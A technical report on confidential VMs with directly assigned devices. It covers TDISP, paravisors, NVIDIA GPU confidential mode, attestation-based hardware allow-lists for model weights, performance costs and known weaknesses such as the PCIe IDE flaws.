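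| Design | Enforcer | What it checks on DMA | What the guest must do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-TIO | Firmware on the security processor, with the IOMMU | The interface's entry in the secure device table, then the owner of the physical page | Check the evidence, validate the register ranges and grant access to private memory | Technical preview; host-side link encryption in Linux, guest support proposed in February |
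| Intel TDX Connect | TDX module, with the IOMMU | The stream, requester ID and T bit, then the module's translation tables | Check the evidence, accept the register and DMA mappings and authorise the start | Guest interface in draft; Linux link-encryption patches under review in March |
| Arm CCA | Realm Management Monitor, with Arm's IOMMU | The page's assigned area and the realm's translation tables | Check the evidence and accept the device through the RMM | Linux support in development |
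| RISC-V CoVE | Software TSM, with the IOMMU | The memory-tracking table and the VM's translation tables | Check the evidence and accept the device through the TSM | Linux support in development |

### Paravisors

If the guest's operating system decides which devices to accept, anyone who gains full control of that system can change the decision. A paravisor moves this decision to a more privileged layer within the same VM.

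On AMD processors, the paravisor runs at privilege level 0, the highest, and the operating system runs at a lower level. On Intel processors, TD partitioning lets the outer part of a confidential VM act as a hypervisor for the operating system inside it. Intel specifies that the host assigns devices to this outer part.

AMD requires the guest to encrypt its messages about trusted devices with the communication key for privilege level 0. A paravisor that withholds this key from the operating system is therefore the only software in the VM that can admit a device. It could check a device's certificate and firmware against an allow-list before giving the operating system access to the device. It could also assign the device a lower privilege level, which would prevent the device from accessing the memory that holds the list.

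A check in the paravisor is more durable than one in the operating system. Suppose a model developer will release its weights only to VMs that use certain GPUs. With an ordinary guest, the developer has to inspect the whole system image and confirm that no administrator can turn off the check after launch. With a paravisor, the developer can focus on a smaller layer that keeps enforcing the list of allowed GPUs even if someone takes over the operating system. The developer still has to consider whether the operating system could leak the weights another way.

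The best-known example is OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor that Microsoft developed for its Azure cloud. OpenHCL can present familiar virtual disks and network cards to the operating system and forward requests to the actual devices. This lets a tenant run an operating system that doesn't support confidential hardware. Microsoft built OpenHCL mainly for compatibility and for services such as a virtual security chip, but it would also be a suitable place to enforce an allow-list because it sits between the operating system and the devices.

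A tenant could start a VM without the paravisor, so an outside key holder still has to check the launch measurement. On AMD processors, a cooperative host could also pass data to an unlisted card through shared memory, even though the paravisor controls admission.

### Trusted hypervisors

A trusted hypervisor could close that gap because it controls both ordinary device access and access to private memory. It could refuse to assign an unlisted card to the VM at all. It would also have to control which software can read the VM's shared pages, since an untrusted driver could otherwise copy their data to the card.

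Google's pKVM, the protected version of Linux's KVM hypervisor used in Android, separates managing VMs from controlling access to their memory. At boot, a small hypervisor takes a higher privilege level than the main Linux kernel. The kernel still schedules VMs and drives most of the hardware, but the small hypervisor controls the page tables that keep the kernel out of a protected VM's memory. It can also use the IOMMU to keep devices out of that memory.

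Android's design for device assignment includes a form of allow-list. The boot loader supplies a description of the devices that a protected VM may receive, and trusted firmware in the VM checks the devices the host offers against that description. The hypervisor confirms that the offered registers are the physical ones.

This method does not need the device to support TDISP. It suits a phone, where the manufacturer solders components to the board at known addresses. In a data centre, technicians can replace a card, so an address identifies a slot rather than a particular device. A server would still need certificates to tell an approved GPU from a substitute.

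Trusted hypervisors are also harder to attest than paravisors on current server chips. AMD's attestation report covers the software that starts inside the VM, including a paravisor, but not the hypervisor, because SEV-SNP assumes the hypervisor may be hostile. To prove which hypervisor is running, the operator needs a separate record of how the server booted, and a verifier needs a reliable way to connect that record to the VM.

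### When the cloud provider supplies the layer

A tenant who uses a provider's paravisor places that provider's code inside the protected VM. The code has more privilege than the tenant's operating system and can generally read the operating system's memory. If the provider also runs the server, the tenant is trusting the company that confidential computing was meant to exclude.

Publishing the source code helps only if someone can show that the running version came from it. A tenant or independent reviewer would need to inspect the code, build it and obtain the same measurement that the processor reports. The provider will also want to patch the paravisor, and each patch changes the measurement. A verifier can either review every release or trust any code the provider signs, including future releases.

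The processor's launch measurement may cover the paravisor but not the operating system that the paravisor starts later. In Azure's design, the paravisor provides a virtual security chip that records the rest of the boot. A verifier therefore checks the paravisor against the processor's measurement and relies on the paravisor's record to check the operating system.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves show how strict a provider-supplied layer can be. An enclave is an isolated VM that a customer creates from an ordinary cloud VM. Amazon's hypervisor gives it no persistent storage or network card, only a local channel to the VM that created it. The hypervisor also produces the enclave's signed attestation evidence.

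This is effectively an allow-list with almost no entries. It protects a customer's secrets from the customer's own administrators, but Amazon supplies the hypervisor, operates the hardware and controls the root of the signatures, so the customer has to trust Amazon for both the restriction and the proof that it is in force.

If an AI company ran its own servers, a regulator could not rely on the provider in this way. The company could supply its own paravisor, leave out the restriction and still report a genuine measurement of it. The regulator, or someone it trusts, would have to specify the permitted paravisor and check for that version.

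### Linux support

Most of this depends on operating-system support that is still incomplete. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides for *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* divide the work on Linux's common framework into four phases: link encryption, the guest's lock and accept steps, private access to memory and registers, and attestation.

The first phase shipped in Linux 6.19 in February 2026, with AMD as the first supported processor maker. A host running this kernel can use the TSM to authenticate a card and encrypt its link. These steps alone do not give the card access to a confidential VM's private memory.

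Intel's part came later, on 28 March 2026, when *PCI/TSM* presented 31 patches for link encryption on TDX machines. The developers called their target of Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive", and the patches were still under review then.

Linux already has some of the host-side code for the second phase. The change history in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025) includes functions to bind an interface to a VM and to carry the guest's requests to the TSM. The host kernel passes on these requests without interpreting them, since the guest does not trust it. But it requires each processor maker's driver to keep requests within a defined scope, and blocks requests outside that scope by default.

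The last recorded change to the framework's core file, in November 2025, left only placeholders for the guest's operations. This suggests that the lock and accept steps were still missing from the test version of Linux 7.2, although the record covers only that file.

In *PCI/TSM*, AMD's February 2026 proposal for implementing these steps, an administrator in the guest writes the name of the TSM to a file called "lock", then writes "1" to a file called "accept". The administrator then loads the device's driver, and DMA to private memory should work without bounce buffers. The patches also change Linux's memory code, which would otherwise force every device in a confidential VM to use shared memory.

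The sequence has to fit with driver loading, because a driver that started too early could set up shared buffers for a device that the guest was about to trust. A companion proposal in *PCI/TSM* adds a way to coordinate acceptance with the driver and with register and DMA setup. The conference slides list drivers that prepare a device for locking as another open topic.

The third phase involves several parts of the kernel with different maintainers. KVM has to map the device's registers as private, and the IOMMU code has to connect the device to the VM's private memory. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides listed the interfaces for both tasks as still under discussion. AMD publishes development versions that include more of this work, so a company can test the full process before the main Linux kernel supports it.

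Attestation comes in the fourth and last phase of this plan. Writing "1" to the accept file records an administrator's decision but does not check that the card is on an allow-list. Until the fourth phase is complete, anyone building a restricted VM has to add that check, include it in the measured image and prevent the tenant's administrator from using the accept file to bypass it.

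## Attaching GPUs to a confidential VM

NVIDIA's GPUs can join a confidential VM without TDISP by using a confidential mode. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, the next generation. The GPU and the NVIDIA driver inside the VM encrypt the data they send each other and exchange it through shared memory that the host can read. The GPU never accesses the VM's private memory.

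The host's trusted layer is therefore not involved in admitting the GPU. Neither AMD's security processor nor Intel's TDX module records that the GPU belongs to the VM, and the guest does all the checking.

### From reset to ready

The VM must already run under AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, and it receives whole GPUs rather than virtual functions. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, outline the procedure, and Gu and colleagues worked out many of the details by intercepting the driver's messages to an H100:

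1. The host switches on confidential mode. The setting sits in a memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. A host operator can leave it off, so the guest has to check it.
2. The GPU boots. A small security processor on the chip starts first, after its boot ROM has checked its firmware. The guest's driver then supplies more firmware from unprotected memory. The GPU copies each image in and checks NVIDIA's signature before running it, so the host gains nothing by altering the original.
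3. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and raises a firewall against the host.
4. The driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU, and both ends derive their encryption keys from the shared secret. An H100 uses 44 keys, with separate ones for commands, error reports and each direction of each copy engine.
5. The guest fetches the GPU's certificates and measurements and checks them.
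6. The guest marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts to accept work.
7. When the VM shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before anyone else can use it.

Under TDISP, the TSM holds the session with the device. In this setup, the guest's driver holds it, so an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel also gets the session keys.

To load a model, the driver encrypts the weights in private memory with AES-256-GCM and places the ciphertext in a staging buffer, NVIDIA's version of the bounce buffer. A copy engine, a DMA unit with its own encryption hardware, fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way. The GPU holds the keys, unlike the network card in the earlier example.

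Each end also keeps a counter that feeds into the encryption of every message. If the host replays an old message, the counter no longer matches and the check fails. A counter value must never repeat under the same key, so a long-running job eventually needs a new key. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 (2025) list key rotation as unsupported on Blackwell and in one of Hopper's multi-GPU modes. In that Hopper mode, an exhausted counter crashes the application, and the only way to get new keys is to restart the VM.

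The firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers and all of its protected memory from the host. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that confidential mode disables the hardware debugging port and restricts the server's management controller to basic health information. Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters, which could reveal what a workload is doing. Developers who need the counters can use a separate developer-tools mode.

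Data inside the protected region is in plaintext. The H100's memory shares a package with the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips, encrypts its traffic to those chips.

### Checking the evidence

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU's certificate chain starts at NVIDIA's root, continues through certificates for the model, the provisioner and the individual GPU, and ends with the key that signs the GPU's attestation reports. The GPU derives this signing key from its fused secret and firmware measurements.

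The GPU supplies the last two certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of the real one.

An attestation report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and the card's firmware. The verifier uses these identifiers to download NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values, then compares the report's measurements with those lists. It also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. A tenant can run the verifier inside the VM or use NVIDIA's remote service, which also checks the processor's evidence.

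This gives NVIDIA some control over which GPUs a VM accepts. If it revokes a GPU's certificate, every verifier that consults the service should reject that GPU. NVIDIA also publishes the expected values, so a standard verifier accepts only NVIDIA-approved firmware.

The standard check passes any genuine, unrevoked NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware, so allowing only particular GPUs requires another rule that checks the device identity certificate. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that Hopper systems with firmware bundle 1.8.0 or later do not support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier, so a firmware allow-list that names only old versions would exclude updated machines.

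The next step after the check is to set the ready bit. In full confidential mode, the driver refuses all workloads until this bit is set. According to NVIDIA, either the attestation software or the user can set it. The bit therefore shows only that someone in the guest decided to proceed, since a tenant with administrator rights could set it without checking anything. In developer-tools mode, the bit is on from the start, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

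An outside key holder therefore should not assume that a working GPU is approved. It needs either to check for itself the GPU's evidence, tied to the particular VM, or to approve a measured guest image that sets the bit only after checking the list.

### The H100 study

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but not of most of the GPU's firmware or the software for CUDA, its platform for running programs on GPUs. To see how well the protections hold, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University added monitoring code to the open drivers, loaded modified libraries to observe the closed components, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested driver versions 550 and 570 on a server with eight H100s and AMD processors with SEV-SNP, but could attach only one GPU to a VM.

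One test of the firewall used a program that acts as a hostile host and reads the H100's entire 16 MB register space as four-byte fields, about 4.2 million in all. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned values and 80.25% returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned errors, and 0.02% (1,042 fields) still returned values.

The firewall hides almost all of the registers from the host. NVIDIA does not document most of these registers, so the researchers could not tell what the remaining 1,042 reveal, and they asked the company why the host needs them. A zero could mean that a register is hidden or that the address is empty. The program only read the registers, so the scan does not show what a host could change by writing to them.

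The researchers then traced six routes by which data crosses between the VM and the GPU.

| Route | What is protected | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's system processor | The contents of commands and replies | Queue headers and positions, which could let it reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the system processor | The data in both directions | Timing, which distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
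| Reports of memory faults | The contents of the reports | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified memory, which gives the processor and GPU one address space | Most queues and all changeable commands | The queue of the channel that sets up the others, though signatures protect its commands |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | The integrity of the erase commands | The commands themselves, and the signals that report completion |
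| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The command queue is the most serious of these. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command and then examined the shared memory from the hypervisor. They found a table with the address of every queue element, followed by plaintext headers. A host could follow the VM's requests to the GPU as they happened and might interfere with their order by changing the queue positions, but it could not read or forge the commands. The timing leak is milder. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer.

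The CUDA route matters most to a model's owner because it carries the weights and the user's data. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA driver fetch encryption keys from the kernel driver, but could not follow what it did with them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a test that copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 GPU to a confidential VM. The driver's decryption calls covered 8.44 GiB, which suggests that all of the copied data crossed the link encrypted. The test was not a security audit and used a newer GPU, but its result fits NVIDIA's description.

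None of the six findings would let a host pass off one GPU as another. They affect a workload's privacy, and in some cases the order in which it runs, more than they affect an allow-list. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA, and later drivers may behave differently.

### Eight GPUs in one VM

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. In servers with eight GPUs, the traffic passes through NVSwitch chips. The original confidential mode allowed only one GPU per VM, so it did not need to protect these links.

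For Hopper, NVIDIA introduced a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server to a single confidential VM. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs, because encrypting that too would have slowed Hopper down too much. No other tenant has a GPU on the same switches, but an attacker who could tap the links or the switches could read the traffic between GPUs.

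The switches handle plaintext in this mode, so the tenant has to trust them too. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the mode's general release, attestation covers the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches. A verifier therefore needs acceptable evidence from twelve devices, and a single switch with the wrong firmware should make the server fail attestation.

Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers, and a tenant cannot take only some of the GPUs. The one advantage for restricting a VM's hardware is that the permitted set is fixed and easy to describe.

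Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware and supports up to eight GPUs in one VM, but software support came later. When NVIDIA released driver 580 in August 2025, B200 servers could attach only one GPU to each confidential VM, a limit the company called temporary. A user later confirmed in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run inference and training on eight B200s in confidential mode.

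When NVLink traffic is encrypted, someone who taps a cable or switch should see only ciphertext, so keeping the data secret depends less on trusting the switches. The switches can still interrupt the traffic they carry.

### Rack-scale systems

In an eight-GPU server, one VM can have every GPU attached and collect all the attestation evidence. In rack-scale systems such as NVIDIA's GB200, one NVLink network connects GPUs in many separate server trays, so a job that spans the rack would need several VMs. Each VM would have to check evidence about the GPUs attached to the others before exchanging data with them.

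NVIDIA's software can divide a rack's NVLink network into partitions to control which GPUs may communicate over it. NVIDIA's driver notes describe a default mode in which a GPU must reset before it moves between partitions. If the host operator controls the partitions, they separate tenants from each other but do not restrict the operator. A regulator relying on the partitions would need attested evidence of how the operator had set them.

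Nertney and Mandakolathur describe confidential configurations of at most eight GPUs with an AMD or Intel processor. The GB200 doesn't fit that description in either size or processor, which is NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace. The best indication that it supports confidential mode is a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, which states that the small GB10 chip lacks this mode and that the limit is specific to the GB10. That hints at support in larger Grace-Blackwell systems, but one forum reply is thin evidence, and it doesn't explain how such a system would work.

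### Trusted I/O in released drivers

NVIDIA designed Blackwell to support TDISP and IDE, which together would remove the staging buffers. The August 2025 white paper describes this approach in one place as an alternative for customers with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, and in another as a future feature. That month's release notes list only staging buffers.

Later drivers still relied on staging buffers alone. Gu and colleagues found this for both Hopper and Blackwell in the notes for driver 590, and Asad and Grunseid observed it on B200s with driver 595.71.05 in June 2026. Blackwell's hardware was therefore capable of trusted I/O, but no driver had been shown to support it as of mid-2026. The Linux support that a guest needs to accept a TDISP device was also incomplete, as the previous section described.

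A buyer should still check which configurations are currently supported. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that support changes quickly and that a configuration validated for one GPU generation, firmware version or type of interconnect is not automatically validated for another.

Besides speeding up copying, full TDISP support would involve the host's trusted layer in admitting the GPU, and it could also help with networking. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's notes for driver 580 list that feature as incompatible with confidential mode. Data bound for another server must therefore return to the VM through a staging buffer, and the VM must then encrypt it again for the network and copy it into a second buffer for the card.

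### What confidential mode costs

Few companies would accept a rule requiring confidential mode if it severely slowed GPUs. NVIDIA has compared the same workload with the mode on and off, as have Asad and Grunseid. Both comparisons used Intel processors.

NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a server with B300 GPUs. Its table shows performance losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests, although it advertises "up to 98%" of ordinary performance.

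Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which is separate from NVIDIA but, judging by its name, may have its own interest in a favourable result. They tested several models on B200s and found similar losses for well-configured inference, but much larger losses for unmodified software and for training.

| Workload | Throughput lost | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on B300s, prompts of 1,024 tokens | 2.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
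| Inference on B300s, prompts of 8,192 tokens | 1.0–3.6% | NVIDIA |
| Inference on one B200, patched software | Under 1% in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on four B200s | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one B200, unpatched software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

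The GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed because it works on plaintext in its own memory. The losses come from communication.

Each time the processor submits work to the GPU, the encrypted command channel adds a delay. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. For inference on one GPU, they estimate the cost of generating each token with a simple formula:

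added time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds.

For a model with 9 billion parameters that needed about 185 submissions per step, the formula predicts about 2.2 milliseconds of extra time per step. In a test with small batches of requests, the measured step time grew by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third. The fixed delay matters less with larger batches because each step takes longer anyway.

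Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long sequence of GPU operations and submitting it all at once. In a synthetic test with 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor submitted the operations separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted them together.

The loss of 34–39% had a different cause. Serving software usually copies finished tokens back from the GPU while the GPU computes the next ones, but confidential mode forced the software to wait for each copy, which left the GPU idle. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss in most tests, although the loss was still 6.5% with one combination of long prompts and long answers.

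With several GPUs, NVLink encryption becomes the main source of overhead. Asad and Grunseid found that direct copies between GPUs lost 11–18% of their bandwidth, and that small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They reported a 10% loss for all-reduce, an operation that combines results from every GPU, but the speeds they list, 185 and 156 GB/s, imply about 16%. A contributor to NVIDIA's forum had earlier described the encryption as running at or near full line speed.

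How much of this reaches the user depends on how a company divides the model among its GPUs. In one test, pairs of GPUs shared the work of each attention layer and had to combine their results constantly. The loss rose from 9.0% with prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. With a different model, split so that each GPU handled its own attention calculations, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts got longer. Training also combines results across GPUs constantly, which explains why it loses more than most inference.

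Copying data between the processor and a GPU slows down the most. With confidential mode on, Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s with it off. They don't explain the difference between the two results. At those speeds, filling a B200's 183 GB of usable memory would take about 18 or 52 seconds instead of 4. This matters little for a server that loads a model once and runs it for days, but much more for one that swaps models frequently.

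Neither set of measurements covers traffic between servers, where Asad and Grunseid expect confidential mode to cause more difficulty. Their figure of 10–13% overhead for training on one machine therefore probably understates the overhead for a large cluster.

### Other makers' accelerators

Researchers proposed confidential GPUs before NVIDIA sold one. Gu and colleagues describe Graviton (2018), which changed the GPU's command processor, and HIX (2019), which changed the connection between the GPU and the CPU. Graviton was tested only in emulation because its designers could not modify NVIDIA's hardware. HIX did not protect against physical attacks on the connection or on GPU memory. Other teams tried to secure existing GPUs with software alone.

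Researchers have done similar work on IPUs and NPUs, two other kinds of AI chip, and on GPUs attached to Arm processors. Gu and colleagues note that researchers can generally customise IPU and NPU hardware more freely, so they can build protection into the chip itself.

NVIDIA's scheme relies on NVIDIA's own driver, certificates and lists of expected measurements, so a guest cannot use it to admit another company's accelerator. A VM with accelerators from several companies would need either a separate scheme for each company or a common standard such as TDISP.

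## Problems that remain with direct assignment

TDISP does not make the code inside a device safe, and the host operator can still interrupt the connection. Some of the remaining problems are fixable mistakes in a standard, a driver or a card's firmware. Others follow from the design, so fixing bugs would not remove them.

*CVM-Store* (October 2026), a paper on storage for confidential VMs, described TDISP as not yet widely available commercially. Few people have therefore had a working system to attack, and most of the evidence about TDISP's weaknesses comes from specifications, vendors' security advisories and debates among developers.

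### Firmware inside the device

Once a guest accepts a network card, the card's firmware can read and write the guest's private memory. A bug in that firmware can do as much harm as a bug in the guest's own kernel. The manufacturer could exploit such a bug, as could anyone able to install firmware on the card. Someone who can only send packets to the card might also exploit one, because the card processes incoming packets before the guest's software sees them. A malformed packet could give an attacker control of the firmware and, through DMA, access to the VM's memory.

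Attestation detects firmware that differs from the approved version, but not flaws in the approved version itself. The guest receives a fingerprint of the firmware but usually cannot read the code, as with most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware, so the tenant relies on the manufacturer's review. An attacker who controls the DSM can also keep an interface running after an event that should put it into the error state.

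When a manufacturer fixes a firmware flaw, whoever keeps the allow-list can remove the old version, but installing the new one can be disruptive. Intel's TDX Connect specification notes that a host sometimes has to disconnect a card to update its firmware and prove the update to a new tenant. The host can disconnect the card only when no VM holds any of its interfaces, so unless the card supports live updates, an update interrupts every tenant using it.

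Direct assignment requires trusting firmware that nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect. This is a limit of the design, whereas a firmware bug is an implementation fault. Bad firmware threatens both secrecy and integrity, but it does not let an unapproved card pass as an approved one unless the attacker also obtains a signing key. On AMD machines, privilege levels can limit how much memory bad firmware reaches.

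### Drivers that trust their hardware

Driver developers have traditionally assumed that hardware follows its specification. A driver might read a length from a device and copy that many bytes without checking that they fit. The missing check hardly matters in an ordinary VM, because a hostile hypervisor can already read and change everything in the VM. But in a confidential VM, a hypervisor could present a fake device that supplies a false length, causing the driver to overwrite part of the kernel's memory.

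An attacker who takes over the VM's kernel through a driver bug can read the VM's secrets and alter its results. If the kernel also enforces the device allow-list, the attacker can skip the check and admit any device. Driver bugs are therefore among the few problems with direct assignment that can break confidentiality, integrity and device restriction together.

Linux developers argued in January 2023 about how much of this the guest should have to defend against. In *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, Cameron (2023) quotes the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who asked why confidential VMs couldn't simply require hardware attestation from their devices, so that nobody would have to worry about the guest. Another developer answered that the standards were too far off to depend on.

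Those standards now exist, and attestation keeps a fake card away from private memory. Drivers still need to be written carefully, because the guest has to read a device's configuration registers, which the host controls, before it can decide whether to accept the device. The host also keeps some control over interrupts.

A host can still inject some interrupts into a TDX guest, according to Intel's security specification for Linux guest kernels. The TDX module stops the host from using the processor's posted-interrupt mechanism to inject vectors 0 to 30, which processors reserve for their own exceptions, but the host can inject other vectors. Intel therefore requires developers to audit the code that handles those vectors and to fuzz it by feeding it large amounts of malformed input.

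The host can also fail to deliver interrupts that one of the VM's processor cores sends to another. If a request to discard an old address translation never arrives and the sending core continues without a response, another core could still be using the old page. Intel requires the kernel to crash or stop the operation when such an interrupt is missing.

Researchers have built many tools for finding driver bugs. *VIA* (2021), a study of the device interfaces of protected VMs, cites USBFuzz, which emulates USB devices to test their drivers, and Agamotto, which uses VM checkpoints to speed up such tests. It also cites a device filter that Intel wrote for TDX guests in 2020. A filter protects the guest with little effort by keeping it from starting drivers it does not need. However, it does not protect against bugs in the drivers the guest does need, and a GPU driver is hard to audit because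 it is very large and new versions are released often.

An audit of the kernel can also miss application code that handles device input. *CVM-Store* describes frameworks, such as SPDK for storage and DPDK for networking, that let an application operate a device's registers directly to save time. The application then handles whatever a malicious device returns, so its code needs the same scrutiny as a driver's.

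### Flaws in PCI Express encryption

IDE should let a receiver detect any packet that someone has altered, replayed or moved out of its permitted order. On 9 December 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three gaps. They lie in the standard itself, so a maker could follow it faithfully and still produce a vulnerable chip. Four Intel employees found them, and The Hacker News (2025) lists the name of each:

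- Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612): a missing check at the receiving port may let packets arrive in the wrong order. A card might, for instance, write a packet into memory and then reply to the driver that it has finished. If the reply overtook the write, the driver would read whatever the memory held before.
- Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613): each read request carries a tag that matches it to its reply. If a request times out and the sender reuses the tag, a reply to the old request could pass for a reply to the new one.
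- Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614): writes can still be in transit when a card moves from one VM to another. The receiver may then process the old VM's writes as part of the new binding.

All three threaten integrity. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) adds that the second and third can also break confidentiality, because data may reach the wrong VM. None of the published descriptions suggests that an attacker can learn the link keys or make an unapproved card pass attestation.

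In its advisory, Intel (2025) describes the attacker as privileged software on the host and the attack as highly complex. It rates each flaw as low severity, with scores of 3.0 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 1.8 on version 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the third flaw a medium score of 6.5 on CVSS version 3.

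The scores are low partly because the attacker needs a lot of privilege. This offers little reassurance to a tenant who chose a confidential VM because the host operator has that privilege. Such a tenant can take more reassurance from how difficult the attack is.

Of the 25 organisations listed by the CERT Coordination Center, AMD and Intel are affected, while NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight are not. The status of the other 19, including Arm, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, was unknown at publication. Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores as affected, and AMD believes its EPYC 9005 series may be.

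PCI-SIG has drafted a change to versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, which makers can also apply to products based on version 5. The fixes will come as firmware and hardware updates. Intel has issued guidance for each flaw. For the third, it also recommends the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected with version 2.1 of the TDX module, so many users should receive this extra defence when they first get TDX Connect. AMD lists no fix in its notice and says it is waiting for more details from PCI-SIG.

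None of these notices covers how the corrections affect speed. The CERT Coordination Center warns that operating systems and applications may not detect an attack, because IDE works below them. A tenant therefore has to require corrected firmware, which a verifier can check for only after each maker has identified the corrected versions.

### Traffic between two devices

A PCI Express switch can forward packets between two cards below it without sending them up to the processor. The IOMMU is part of the processor, so it never checks those packets. If a GPU shares a switch with a malicious network card, that card could try to read the GPU's memory directly, and a hostile host could configure the switch to allow it.

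TDISP blocks much of the access that a neighbouring card could gain by sending packets directly to an interface. These packets do not arrive over the interface's own encrypted stream, so the interface denies them access to protected ranges, but they can still reach unprotected ranges.

Servers also have Access Control Services (ACS), a group of settings that can force traffic between cards to go through the processor. Intel's module controls these settings at the root port. Switches below the root port remain outside the trusted area, because selective IDE streams are meant to remove the need to trust them.

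Data from a GPU to a network card has to travel up to the processor and back down, which lengthens the route and takes bandwidth from other traffic. Manufacturers could build direct encrypted streams between devices, but the trusted layer would then need another way to confirm that the same VM had accepted both devices.

An allow-list of PCI Express devices does not restrict a card's other connections, such as NVLink between GPUs or a SmartNIC's network port. A VM could admit only approved GPUs over PCI Express and still send work to unapproved ones through these links. TDISP's address checks do not cover the links. To exclude other accelerators, a verifier therefore needs either evidence of how the operator has configured the links or measured guest software that blocks their use.

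### Devices that cache address translations

A DMA request normally waits while the IOMMU translates its address. Address Translation Services (ATS) let a card request a translation once, store it, and mark later requests as already translated, which leaves the IOMMU less to check. A compromised card could mark a request as translated when its address never came from the IOMMU, and an uncompromised card could keep using an old translation after the page has been reassigned to another VM. Either could break confidentiality and integrity, possibly for VMs that never accepted the card.

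Intel sees the risk of devices inventing addresses as a reason to limit ATS. Under its specification, the TDX module may allow ATS for devices built into the processor but might refuse it for external cards unless the platform has a suitable access control. A plug-in GPU or network card may therefore be unable to use its own translation cache, which slows workloads that access memory in scattered places.

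For old translations, the module keeps count of the caches that still need clearing. Suppose a VM has cards behind two IOMMUs and gives up a private page:

1. The host blocks the page, and the module records the VM's current epoch, a number that marks periods in its memory management.
2. The host asks the module to start a new epoch. The module notes that two IOMMUs may hold translations from the old one.
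3. The host requests that each IOMMU clear its cache. The count falls to one and then to zero.
4. The host asks to remove the page. The module agrees only if the processor's own caches are also clear.

The host can stall at any step, but then it does not get the page back. If the module's code is correct, this closes the gap for translations in the IOMMU. For translations cached inside the card, the module also depends on the card to discard entries on command, so firmware that does not do so remains a danger.

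### Reset, removal and reassignment

When a VM gives up a device, the next VM must not receive the previous VM's data or access. Intel's module enforces the host's part of this. It sends the card a stop request, and the card should then finish or discard its outstanding traffic. The module also blocks assignment of the interface to another VM until the host has removed the register mappings and trusted DMA mappings.

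The module cannot check whether the card has erased its own memory. AMD notes that TDISP requires devices to isolate guest data from host software, so the manufacturer is responsible for this. If the firmware doesn't erase the memory properly, a later tenant or the host could recover model weights or packets left by the previous VM, and the previous tenant would probably never find out.

A guest can erase its data from a device before releasing it, but a hostile host can take the device away without warning, and then only the device can erase the data. Intel's module also lets a host abandon its connection to a device that has stopped responding. The module keeps the VM's private memory safe by making sure that the encrypted link is off and the device's interface is no longer bound to the VM, but the device may still hold data.

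Storage makes the problem worse because drives retain data. *CVM-Store* points out that TDISP does not protect data at rest. A tenant who accepts an SSD still needs to encrypt files in the VM or rely on a self-encrypting drive. Encrypting in the VM uses processor time that direct access was supposed to save.

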